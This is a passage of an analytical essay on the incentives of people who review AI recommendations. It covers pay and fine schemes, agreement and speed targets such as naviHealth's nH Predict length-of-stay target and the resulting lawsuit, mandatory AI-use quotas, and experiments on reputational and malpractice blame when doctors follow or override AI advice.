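At the same 1% error rate, the employer could instead pay 37.5 cents per case and charge the reviewer $50 for every AI error that gets through. More effort would save the reviewer as much in fines as it would have earned under the $50 bonus, so the reviewer would again choose to catch half of the errors. One error would get through in every 200 cases, making the average fine 25 cents per case. The employer's net cost would be 12.5 cents per case, which equals the cost of the reviewer's effort. A reviewer who copied every AI answer would lose an average of 12.5 cents per case. If the error rate fell to 0.1%, the fine would have to be $500, but the base pay and the net cost would stay the same.

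Few reviewers would sign such a contract. A reviewer would have to complete 133 cases to earn enough to cover the fine for one missed error. Over 200 cases, even a reviewer who checks exactly as intended has a 26% chance of missing two or more errors and owing the employer money. Most people dislike that risk, so the employer would have to raise the base pay to compensate. A reviewer without savings also couldn't pay the fine.

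Fines can also produce bad overrides. If the employer fines a reviewer only for accepting the AI's errors, the reviewer can avoid every fine by rejecting every recommendation. The employer therefore has to fine the reviewer equally for overriding correct recommendations, and has to catch both mistakes equally often. Suppose an insurer's auditors mostly look for bills it should not have paid, while few patients appeal a denial. A reviewer who is unsure about a claim would be safer denying it, whatever the AI recommended.

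### Reviewers who already earn enough

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) derive a similar formula from a general model of work in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*. Their worker chooses between high effort, which always produces a good result, and low effort, which produces one with probability q. If high effort costs the worker an extra c, the worker will choose it only if the firm pays at least c/(1 − q) for a good result. A reviewer who copies the AI gets a good result with probability 1 − p. Substituting that for q gives c/p, so the minimum pay is again inversely proportional to the AI's error rate.

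But this is a minimum, and the firm may have to pay more just to hire someone. Fahn and colleagues show that when a worker's alternatives are good enough, the firm can motivate high effort at no extra cost by making pay it would owe anyway depend on the result. An employer that has to offer a specialist $60 a case could make $50 of it conditional on a correct answer. The specialist would want some compensation for the risk, but the employer wouldn't face the full cost in the table. An employer that pays a claims reviewer $2 a case has at most $2 to make conditional. The paradox is therefore most severe for quick, poorly paid reviews of a very accurate AI.

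A firm may give up on getting high effort from workers with poor alternatives and instead offer them what Fahn and colleagues call a "bad job", with low pay and little discretion. In their model, AI makes this more common because it saves more effort on acceptable work than on careful work. Both the worker and the firm can end up worse off than without AI.

A firm wouldn't choose to adopt AI on those terms, but its employees may use it anyway. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of firms had bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees in more than 90% of those firms were using personal AI tools for work. An employer that asks for a reviewer's own opinion can't be sure that the opinion didn't come from a chatbot.

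### Checking the AI's work or doing separate work

*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a milder version of the problem. In its model, a financial firm divides the tasks behind an investment between a worker and a machine, and pays the worker only if the investment succeeds. A better machine makes success more likely even if the worker does nothing, so the worker earns more from the machine's contribution. The paper calls this the "free-riding effect".

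However, the bonus itself doesn't have to rise. It equals the cost of the worker's effort divided by the worker's productivity, so it doesn't depend on the machine's quality. The worker and the machine have separate tasks, and doing the worker's tasks well improves the chance of success by the same amount however well the machine does its tasks. Average pay can rise towards the full bonus but can't exceed it. The employer always gains from a better machine in this model, but can lose from one under the contracting paradox.

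If a reviewer's whole job is to check the AI's answers, however, a better AI leaves less for the reviewer to change. This is one argument for giving reviewers some cases to decide on their own and paying them a bonus for that work.

Even in Colliard and Zhao's model, the firm may drop the worker too soon. The firm has to pay the worker for the machine's success as well, so the total pay can exceed the value of the worker's contribution even when that contribution is worth more than the effort it takes. The firm then uses the machine alone, and society loses the value of the contribution minus the effort.

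### Errors that reviewers can predict

All these calculations use an average error rate, as if every recommendation were equally likely to be wrong. If reviewers can tell which recommendations are doubtful, paying for correct answers becomes much cheaper.

Suppose the AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 claims, and 8 of them are among 50 claims it marks as uncertain. The error rate among those 50 is 16%, so paying about $3.13 per correct answer is enough to get half of their errors caught. The employer spends about $144 and corrects four errors. Without knowing which claims were doubtful, the employer would have to pay $49,750 for correct answers across all 1,000 claims to correct five of the 10 errors.

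The Wharton article therefore recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, even over AI that is uniformly reliable. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides some evidence for dividing cases this way. In the study, people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide alone when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases. Also showing people the AI's prediction added almost no further benefit.

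Reviewers who relax when the AI is confident may therefore be using their time well, provided that the confidence is justified. In the claims example, the 950 claims that nobody checks contain only two errors, but that number could rise without the AI becoming any less confident. If the AI fails "rarely, but unpredictably", as the Wharton article says modern AI tools do, the marked cases will contain too few of its errors.

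### Professional pride

The reviewers in these models care only about money and effort. Many real reviewers would do some checking without a bonus, and how this changes the result depends on what they take pride in.

Suppose the reviewer enjoys being thorough, and the satisfaction is worth s dollars per unit of effort. The best choice of effort becomes e = s + pR. With s = 0.3, the reviewer keeps catching at least 30% of the AI's errors however rare they become, at no extra cost to the employer. If the satisfaction comes from catching an error instead, and each catch is worth v dollars to the reviewer, effort is e = p(R + v). Effort then falls as the AI improves, just as it does with a bonus, because there are fewer errors to catch. A manager who praises only successful catches is relying on this second, weaker motive.

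The Wharton article argues that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. This is plausible for someone reviewing hundreds of near-identical cases a day, but the models can't show whether it is true, because how much a reviewer cares is one of their assumptions.

Pride can also distort a reviewer's judgment. Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, model a decision maker who prefers the AI to be wrong, because its mistakes confirm their superiority or let them share the blame. In this model too, a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions, because the decision maker relies on it less.

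Reviewers also differ in skill. Vishnoi (2026) models workers who choose how much to delegate to an AI and how carefully to verify its output. In this model, arbitrarily small differences in workers' ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour. A bonus that keeps one reviewer checking might therefore not stop a slightly less able colleague from accepting every AI recommendation.

### An experiment with recruiters

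Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is the best-known test of whether people check less when the AI is better. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online platform, at their usual rates, to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so each had a right answer. Recruiters could also earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

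Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. The instructions included these accuracy rates, and recruiters had eight practice cases to get used to the AI. The main results come from the last 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
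|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's recommendation | – | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better AI followed it more and spent much less time on each application, as the theory predicts. With a fixed bonus, the formula e = pR implies that effort should fall by 40% when the error rate falls from 25% to 15%, and the time fell by 38%. The close match is probably luck. Recruiters in the two groups clicked to open parts of an application about equally often. Those with the 75% accurate AI also took ten seconds longer than people with no AI. Free-riding can't explain that, since people with no AI had nobody's work to copy. Perhaps it took time to settle disagreements with an AI that was often wrong.

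The claim that recruiters made worse decisions with the better AI has much weaker support. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap was larger on a ten-point measure that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but it was only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) points out that the 85%-accurate AI would have done about ten percentage points better without the recruiters. They rejected roughly 26% of its recommendations although only 15% were wrong, so at least 11% of all their decisions must have been rejections of correct recommendations. Even when the AI's predictions were perfect, and the instructions described them as correct more than 99% of the time, recruiters followed them in only 85% of cases. More checking wouldn't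 necessarily have helped people who were already overriding the AI too often.

Collins also notes that the instructions differed in their wording as well as in the accuracy rates. They described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as performing "well" and making "some". The wording could have influenced recruiters as much as the numbers did. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

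Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people more attentive. The experiment offered everyone the same bonus, so it can't show whether a larger one would have led people to check more, or how much larger it would have had to be.

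## Performance measures that reward agreement with the AI

An employer that can't tell which decisions were right can still judge reviewers on what the software records, such as how often they agree with the AI, how many cases they close, or how much they use the AI. These measures cost almost nothing to collect, but each distorts reviewers' judgment in a different way.

### Rewarding one task and hoping for another

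Steven Kerr, a management scholar, described the general problem in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). One of his examples was an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, and it also tracked the percentage of claims paid within two days. Patients complained about underpayments but seldom about overpayments, and writing to a doctor for clarification lowered the two-day percentage. New employees soon learned the office rule that they should pay a claim when in doubt.

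Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the problem a mathematical form in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version, a reviewer spends time t₁ on checking and t₂ on closing cases, and gets tired according to the total. The employer can measure only the second task, so it pays a salary s plus a bonus of α for each unit of t₂. The reviewer's pay minus the cost of the work is

s + αt₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

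A reviewer who moves an hour from checking cases to closing them is no more tired and earns an extra α in bonus. Even a tiny bonus will therefore lead the reviewer to stop checking. The reviewer will do both tasks only if the last hour spent on each pays the same.

Holmström and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. A reviewer on a flat salary works that much and divides the time between tasks as the employer asks, because there is no reason to prefer either one. If closing cases is worthless without checking, the flat salary is the best contract in this model, even for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk. A small bonus for speed makes the reviewer stop checking entirely because the model treats an hour of either task as equally tiring. Where the two tasks compete less directly, the bonus reduces checking without eliminating it.

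In the model, reviewers earn nothing for checking the AI's recommendations. A bonus for agreeing with the AI is worse, because a reviewer who corrects an error lowers their score.

The damage from an agreement target depends on how the target compares with the AI's error rate, p. A perfect reviewer, who corrected every error and nothing else, would agree with the AI in a share 1 − p of cases. If the employer demands a higher agreement rate, T, the reviewer can correct at most (1 − T)/p of the errors. At the claims desk, where the AI was wrong on 50 of 1,000 claims, a 99% target would allow ten overrides, so at least 40 errors would go through. If the AI made ten errors or fewer, the reviewer could correct them all and still meet the target. An employer that doesn't know the error rate can't tell whether its target prevents reviewers from correcting every error.

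### The naviHealth target

The American company naviHealth set a target of this kind for staff who managed rehabilitation care. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported the target in 2023 for the medical news site STAT, in a series that was a Pulitzer Prize finalist. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, had bought naviHealth in 2020.

The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide publicly funded cover, mostly to people over 65. After a stroke or a broken hip, many needed weeks in a nursing home, and the insurer had to decide how long to keep paying. An algorithm called nH Predict compared each patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. It estimated the length of stay and gave a target discharge date.

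A case manager, often a therapist by training, ran the algorithm, collected the medical records and spoke to the patient. If the patient still seemed unwell near the predicted date, the case manager could press for more days or recommend that the insurer stop paying. One of naviHealth's physicians made the final decision. Two people shared the reviewer's job, and the target in STAT's documents applied to the case managers, who knew the patients better than the physicians did.

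In 2022, naviHealth expected case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted. In 2023, it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The company added up the days across patients, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay no more than 101. If one of them needed five extra days of intravenous antibiotics, the other nine would have to cut a combined four days from their stays.

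Adding up the days across patients left case managers some discretion, because they could give one patient more time if another recovered quickly. The 2023 total also included "short stays", in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. A patient who got worse and went back to hospital would therefore have helped a case manager meet the target.

In STAT's example, only an overrun counts as a miss. Sending every patient home two days early would have met the target, though it departs from the algorithm's predictions as much as keeping them two days late. The measure therefore discouraged disagreement with the algorithm only when it meant a longer stay.

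Chance alone could also push a blameless case manager over the limit. Suppose the predictions average 17 days and are right on average, but individual patients' needs differ from them with a standard deviation of eight days. A case manager who gave each of 300 patients in a year exactly the right stay would still have a 13% chance of finishing more than 3% over the predictions, and a 36% chance of finishing more than 1% over. To reduce that 36% chance to 5%, the case manager would have to send patients home about 0.6 days too soon on average.

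### What case managers said happened when they disagreed

Employees at naviHealth were complaining before these targets were introduced. In 2021, they wrote to one another that physicians were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, although it was clear from the case notes that the patients weren't ready to leave. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Former employees told STAT that managers objected when staff tried to extend care beyond the predicted date, and questioned whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining.

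Three former case managers said that while the targets were in place, naviHealth refused most of their requests for longer stays. They said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, recalled a 78-year-old man who couldn't yet climb the stairs to his home after knee surgery. Medicare's rules didn't seem to her to support a longer stay. A manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down the stairs on his bottom.

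The company fired Lynch in 2023. She said the reasons included her length-of-stay figures and late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Her dismissal therefore doesn't show what would have happened if she had only missed the target.

Lynch also said that naviHealth tracked how many of each case manager's patients appealed, and that a supervisor told her that her number was too high. An appeal is one of the few ways an insurer can learn that it has wrongly stopped paying. If the insurer counts every appeal against the employee regardless of the outcome, employees will want fewer appeals, and the insurer will learn of fewer mistakes. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the company asked patients about their appeals to improve its service.

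UnitedHealth denied giving employees incentives to use the tool to deny care. It said medical directors made the decisions using Medicare's criteria, not "a tool or a performance goal tied to any single quality metric". Its spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and was not applied to individual patients. If a case manager missed the target, the spokesperson said, supervisors looked into the reasons.

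Both sides therefore accept that the target existed and played a part in appraisals. They disagree about whether a good medical reason for a longer stay protected a case manager who missed it. If it did, the target was a way of choosing files for a second look; otherwise, the company was paying case managers to agree with the AI. STAT's documents establish the numbers, but the evidence about what happened to people who missed them comes largely from a few former employees, whose accounts can't show how supervisors treated everyone else.

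The company also had a legitimate reason to question long stays. For decades, nursing homes had made more money by keeping patients longer, and some had billed Medicare for unnecessary care. One former employee supported the algorithm because most patients want to go home, where their risk of infection is lower. Managers at Optum, the UnitedHealth division that ran naviHealth, reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care. But wrongly ending a stay also saves money, so the savings don't show that the decisions were good.

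A target like this also makes the algorithm's accuracy harder to judge. If staff make stays end on the predicted date, the predictions will look accurate whether or not the patients were ready to leave. If those stays then enter the database, the algorithm will learn from them too. When STAT asked, naviHealth couldn't point to any peer-reviewed study that compared the predicted discharge dates with what happened to patients.

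### The Senate inquiry

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business) and two competitors, and its majority staff published the findings in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for skilled nursing home care was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019, and the rise accelerated once naviHealth began managing this care.

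These figures fit the former employees' accounts, but they don't measure the effect of the target. They cover requests for advance approval, whereas the target concerned how long patients stayed once admitted. Much of the increase also came before 2022, the first year for which STAT reported a target. The subcommittee's staff said the data were troubling regardless of whether the refusals came from predictive technology or from people's own discretion.

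They also warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations even if the insurer uses it only to approve requests. Wrong approvals would harm patients less than wrong refusals, but a reviewer who gets used to clicking "accept" would be just as likely to miss them.

### The lawsuit

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

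News reports often repeat the complaint's allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the figure can't be applied to all denials.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed all the claims except those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Those two claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions.

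The families also asked for records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its employees. UnitedHealth had produced such records only for certain medical directors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires these records for all care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this type of care, going back to November 2017. They could show whether a good reason for a longer stay protected an employee from being penalized. The court did not require the company to hand over the algorithm's source code or underlying data, so the case may reveal more about the incentives than about the algorithm's accuracy.

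No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients as a class, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Both dates may be postponed, because at a hearing on 1 September the court extended another deadline and asked the two sides to propose new dates for the rest. Three days later, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denied most of the allegations and argued that the case shouldn't become a class action.

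### Speed quotas

A speed quota indirectly rewards reviewers for agreeing with the AI. Overriding a recommendation usually means writing down a reason or collecting documents, so accepting it is the fastest way to close a case.

Suppose a careful check takes ten minutes, accepting a recommendation without checking takes one, and the reviewer works eight hours a day.

| Cases required per day | Time per case | Cases the reviewer can check carefully |
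|---|---|---|
| 48 | 10 minutes | 100% |
| 100 | 4.8 minutes | 42% |
| 200 | 2.4 minutes | 16% |
| 480 | 1 minute | 0% |

At 200 cases a day, the reviewer has time for about 31 careful checks. If each check has an 80% chance of exposing an error and the reviewer picks cases at random, they will catch about 12% of the AI's errors. The quota does much less harm if the AI flags its low-confidence cases. In the earlier example, the flagged 5% of claims contained 80% of the errors, so checking only those ten claims a day would catch 64% of the errors. A quota can therefore be sensible if it is based on the number of flagged cases, but one based on how fast people can click leaves no time for checking.

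A heavy workload can have the same effect without a formal quota. One naviHealth case manager, who had 27 patients to follow and 40 in one recent week, told STAT that it was impossible to process everything correctly.

Quotas can also rise as AI saves time. In 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee approved a tool that had cut the average review by six to ten minutes in tests, according to the Senate subcommittee's staff. A doctor or nurse still had to verify the main evidence. Nothing was lost if the software only made that evidence faster to find. But if an employer fills all the saved time with more cases, reviewers have none left for files where the software found the wrong pages.

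Another UnitedHealthcare tool made reviews faster and led to more refusals in early tests. According to the committee's minutes, the extra refusals came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be correct, but neither the speed nor the number of refusals could confirm it. To check, the committee would have needed someone to work out the right answers independently.

The most extreme allegation about speed concerns another insurer, Cigna. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, reports that a lawsuit accuses Cigna of using a system called PxDx that let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Nobody can read a medical file in a second, so doctors working at that speed would simply be deferring to the system. The allegation doesn't establish that Cigna set a quota, and the case is still at an early stage. The U.S. District Court's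 *Minute Order* (2026) schedules expert evidence until March 2027.

### Targets for using AI

Some employers require staff to use AI a minimum amount. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large Chinese medical-device company that built an AI assistant to search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. In the first month, only 14.8% of eligible employees tried it. The company then required about 5,000 people to submit at least 200 queries each a month. It warned employees the first time they fell short and fined repeat offenders 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

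The rule got people to try the assistant. Within three months, 59.1% had used it at least once. But among employees who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Queries also surged in the last working days of each month.

The company kept the text of every query, and Gong and colleagues found that 31% were either exact repeats of a query the same person had made earlier that month or unrelated to work. People in the technology industry call this kind of padding "tokenmaxxing", after the tokens, or pieces of text, that language models process.

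After employees complained about the time this took, headquarters halved the target to 100 in July 2025. Some branches told their staff immediately, others waited months, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. Gong and colleagues used these delays to compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut usage by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30%. About 26 of those were repeats or off-task queries. Useful queries fell by fewer than three, which could easily be due to chance.

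Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%. This is weaker evidence than the query counts, because it covers sales staff in only eight branches and the company didn't choose at random which branches switched first. But the branches that switched had followed similar trends to the others beforehand. The study doesn't show whether sales staff sold more because they wasted less time, asked better questions or avoided the end-of-month rush.

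A use target measures how often employees use the AI, not whether they defer to it. An employee could ask the assistant 200 questions and disbelieve every answer, and the company would still count all 200. The harm in this case was wasted time, and Gong and colleagues didn't study whether people trusted the AI too much.

When an AI's only output is a recommended decision, a measure of how much people use it can also be a measure of how often they agree with it. The fashion retailer Zara, for example, could treat the rate at which managers accepted its recommended sale prices as a sign of how widely they had adopted the system, but that rate also measured agreement. A manager who studied every recommendation and rejected half of them for good reasons would look like a reluctant user. An employer that wants people to consider the system's recommendations without always following them should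 count every recommendation they considered, including those they overrode.

At naviHealth, using the algorithm and agreeing with it were separate requirements. A training document told case managers to discuss the algorithm's predictions twice with patients and nursing-home staff, and managers audited a log of these conversations. A case manager could follow this rule and still argue for a longer stay. But the 1% target required agreement, so securing the longer stay counted against the case manager.

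### Where demanding targets do less harm

Demanding targets may not always damage quality. Multitask theory predicts careless work when care brings no reward, so a target should do less harm where bad work is discovered quickly. If a firm orders its software developers to double their output with AI, for example, automated tests and user complaints can expose bad code soon after release, so developers who cut corners run some risk of being caught.

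If output doubled and the firm later had to reverse the same share of changes as before, both the reversals and the changes that lasted would double. That would be a reason not to apply the theory mechanically. The share of reversals would still be an incomplete measure of quality, because a fault can stay in the code for years before anyone finds it.

Claims reviewers are less likely to be caught. If an insurer doubled its claims quota, the share of decisions reversed on appeal might also stay the same, but so few patients appeal that this would be much weaker reassurance.

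### When measuring agreement is reasonable

An agreement measure is easiest to defend where an employer has evidence that overrides are biased or make decisions worse. Most of the bail judges described earlier would have done better by following the algorithm, and the less successful judges gave more weight to factors such as race. The vending-machine company's limit of two overrides per machine worked better than unlimited overrides, and it also forced up the agreement rate.

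The naviHealth target resembled that limit, since case managers could give the extra days it allowed to the patients who needed them most. But the vending-machine company tested its limit against sales, and a wrong decision left a slot in a machine empty. At naviHealth, the allowance was one day in every hundred, and nobody had publicly established the algorithm's accuracy. Medicare also requires insurers to consider each patient's circumstances, so one patient's right to a longer stay can't depend on how quickly others recover.

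An employer can also use agreement rates to decide which files to read, without tying pay to those rates. Suppose a loan officer overrides the AI's approvals for 2% of applicants from one part of a city and 8% of applicants from another, although the AI rated both groups equally safe. With 500 applicants in each group, that is 10 refusals against 40, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The officer may be prejudiced, or may know that a large employer in the second area is about to close. A manager can find out which by reading the 40 files, whereas a bonus for agreement would discourage prejudiced and well-informed overrides alike.

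## Reputation and blame when a person and the AI disagree

A reviewer on a flat salary, with no target for agreeing with the AI, still has personal reasons to accept or override it. Managers decide who gets promoted, colleagues notice mistakes, and after a disaster a court may ask who was at fault. In Holmström's standard model of career concerns, nobody knows how able a worker is, so employers judge ability by results and adjust later pay to match. The worker therefore makes an effort even without a bonus.

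Reputation can therefore partly replace a pay scheme. But it rewards reviewers for looking competent, and which choice looks more competent depends on what onlookers believe about people who agree with the AI and people who override it.

### Reporting the boss's opinion

Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) describes a manager who can't verify a subordinate's work directly and so compares it with the manager's own opinion. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the manager and a subordinate who investigates are each right 90% of the time, independently. They will agree 82% of the time, while a subordinate who guesses will agree with the manager only half the time. Agreement is therefore evidence that the subordinate investigated, and paying for agreement encourages investigation.

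If subordinates are paid for matching the manager's opinion and have some idea of what it is, they move their reports towards it, and the manager loses the independent information that the job was supposed to provide. Stronger rewards for agreement produce more effort but less honesty, so a firm may prefer weaker rewards even though its staff will then investigate less.

When the AI's answer replaces the boss's opinion, the reviewer can see what to match on the screen instead of having to guess. Agreement then becomes evidence of copying, rather than of work as in the original example. A reviewer who copies the AI agrees with it 100% of the time. If the AI, like the reviewer, is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who investigates independently and reports the result agrees with it 82% of the time.

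The AI doesn't award promotions, however, so the pressure to conform has to come from people who treat its answer as the standard. A manager does this by demanding a written explanation for every override but never for an acceptance. A human boss may also change their mind after hearing a good argument, which gives a subordinate some reason to bring bad news, but a manager who only counts disagreements with the AI never hears the argument.

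Prendergast's reasoning also suggests a remedy, which is to have reviewers record an answer before they see the AI's. They then have nothing to copy, so agreement is again evidence that they did the work. The employer has to pay for a full review of every case handled this way.

### Safety in making the same mistake

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein gave a different reason to conform in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In their model, two managers make an investment decision one after the other. Some managers are able and some aren't, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. Able managers tend to reach the same conclusion because they pick up the same real information, while the others respond to noise. A manager who makes a mistake alone therefore looks like one who responded to noise, but if both managers make the same mistake, onlookers may conclude that misleading information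 fooled two able people.

Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers all receive the same information, which points to the right answer 80% of the time, and the rest do no better than chance. Two managers decide in turn, and onlookers assume that each acted on their own information. If both are wrong, onlookers lower their estimate of the chance that the second manager is able from 50% to 46%. If only the second is wrong, the estimate falls to 13%. It rises to 65% if both are right, but only to 53% if the second alone is right. A second manager who disagrees with the first would therefore have to be about 88% sure before saying so was better for their reputation. If wrongly agreeing and wrongly disagreeing do equal harm, the firm would want to hear the disagreement whenever the second manager was more than 50% sure.

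The same reasoning applies to an AI if onlookers think good reviewers and the AI use the same evidence. A reviewer who accepts a bad recommendation can then say the case would have fooled anyone.

### The argument from blame

The herding model supports a common argument for why reviewers defer:

1. When a decision turns out badly, onlookers ask whether a competent person could have made it.
2. They treat the AI's recommendation as evidence of what a competent person would have done.
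3. They therefore blame a reviewer less for an error shared with the AI than for an error made against its advice.
4. Successful overrides don't earn enough credit to make up the difference, partly because nobody sees the harm they prevented.

If all this is true, reviewers will accept some recommendations that they believe are wrong. Suppose a reviewer thinks the AI is wrong with probability r, and expects blame A for wrongly accepting its recommendation and blame B for wrongly overriding it. The average blame is rA for accepting and (1 − r)B for overriding, so overriding is safer for the reviewer only if r is greater than B / (A + B). If a wrong override brings three times as much blame as a wrong acceptance, the reviewer has to be more than 75% sure that the AI is wrong before overriding is safer. In the earlier example of a refused cancer treatment, good judgment required an override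 whenever the probability that the AI was wrong exceeded 9%.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the third step by asking American adults to judge a doctor's decision. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The analysis covered 1,356 people who passed the comprehension checks.

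Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts commonly leave the decision to a jury. The table compares doctors who gave the same dose and caused the same harm, so only the AI's recommendation differs.

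| Who judged | Dose given | Rating if the AI recommended it | Rating if the AI recommended the other dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| | High | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| US adults, repeat study | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| | High | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.30 |
| | High | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.07 |
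| German doctors | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 | 0.24 |
| | High | 6.07 | 5.31 | 0.76 |

Every group rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had recommended the same dose, which supports the third step of the argument. But the effect among Americans was only about a third as large in the repeat study, and two of the German differences (0.07 and 0.24) could easily be due to chance. Attitudes to AI may have changed between the studies. The question was also worded differently, and the later participants had to imagine themselves deciding a lawsuit.

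People also weighed the AI's recommendation against ordinary medical custom. When the AI recommended the high dose, a doctor could either accept the recommendation or refuse it and follow custom. In the repeat study, all three groups judged the doctor about equally either way. Doctors therefore have the clearest reason to comply with an AI when it recommends what most doctors would do anyway.

These ratings measure blame after harm has occurred. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is extremely confident that the AI is wrong may still be safer rejecting its advice, because doing so makes harm less likely. The participants also did not hear competing expert witnesses, as jurors would in a real trial.

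### When the AI finds what a radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025, in which 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), one group's story didn't mention AI. The other four groups read that an AI either had or hadn't detected the abnormality, and some participants also saw the AI's error rates.

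AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by a company that sells such AI, reports that 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable when the AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, the radiologist gained little protection, according to the podcast Code & Cure. Disagreeing with a correct AI therefore brought extra blame in this study, which is all the argument from blame needs, but making the same mistake as the AI may protect a reviewer less than they hope.

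AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew the AI's error rates. This makes sense because a radiologist has good reason to dismiss a flag from an AI that flags many healthy scans. An employer could reduce unfair blame by showing the AI's false-alarm rate next to every disputed decision.

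The order of work also affects blame. In a 2026 follow-up, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. They were more lenient if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The first reading showed that the radiologist had made an independent judgment. Nobody yet knows whether that reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses the bleed, according to AJMC (2026).

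Outside these experiments, agreeing with an AI is not in itself a legal defence. Most legal experts still consider the professional responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, and a patient can sue a doctor who negligently follows bad AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. The review endorses a recommendation that doctors record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, with a reason beyond the fact that the AI gave it.

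There is some evidence of the same effect outside medicine. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) cites Alex Albright's finding that a lenient bail recommendation changes judges' decisions even when the information about the defendant's risk stays the same. Albright's results are consistent with judges using the recommendation to avoid blame if a release goes wrong.

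### Overriding the AI to look competent

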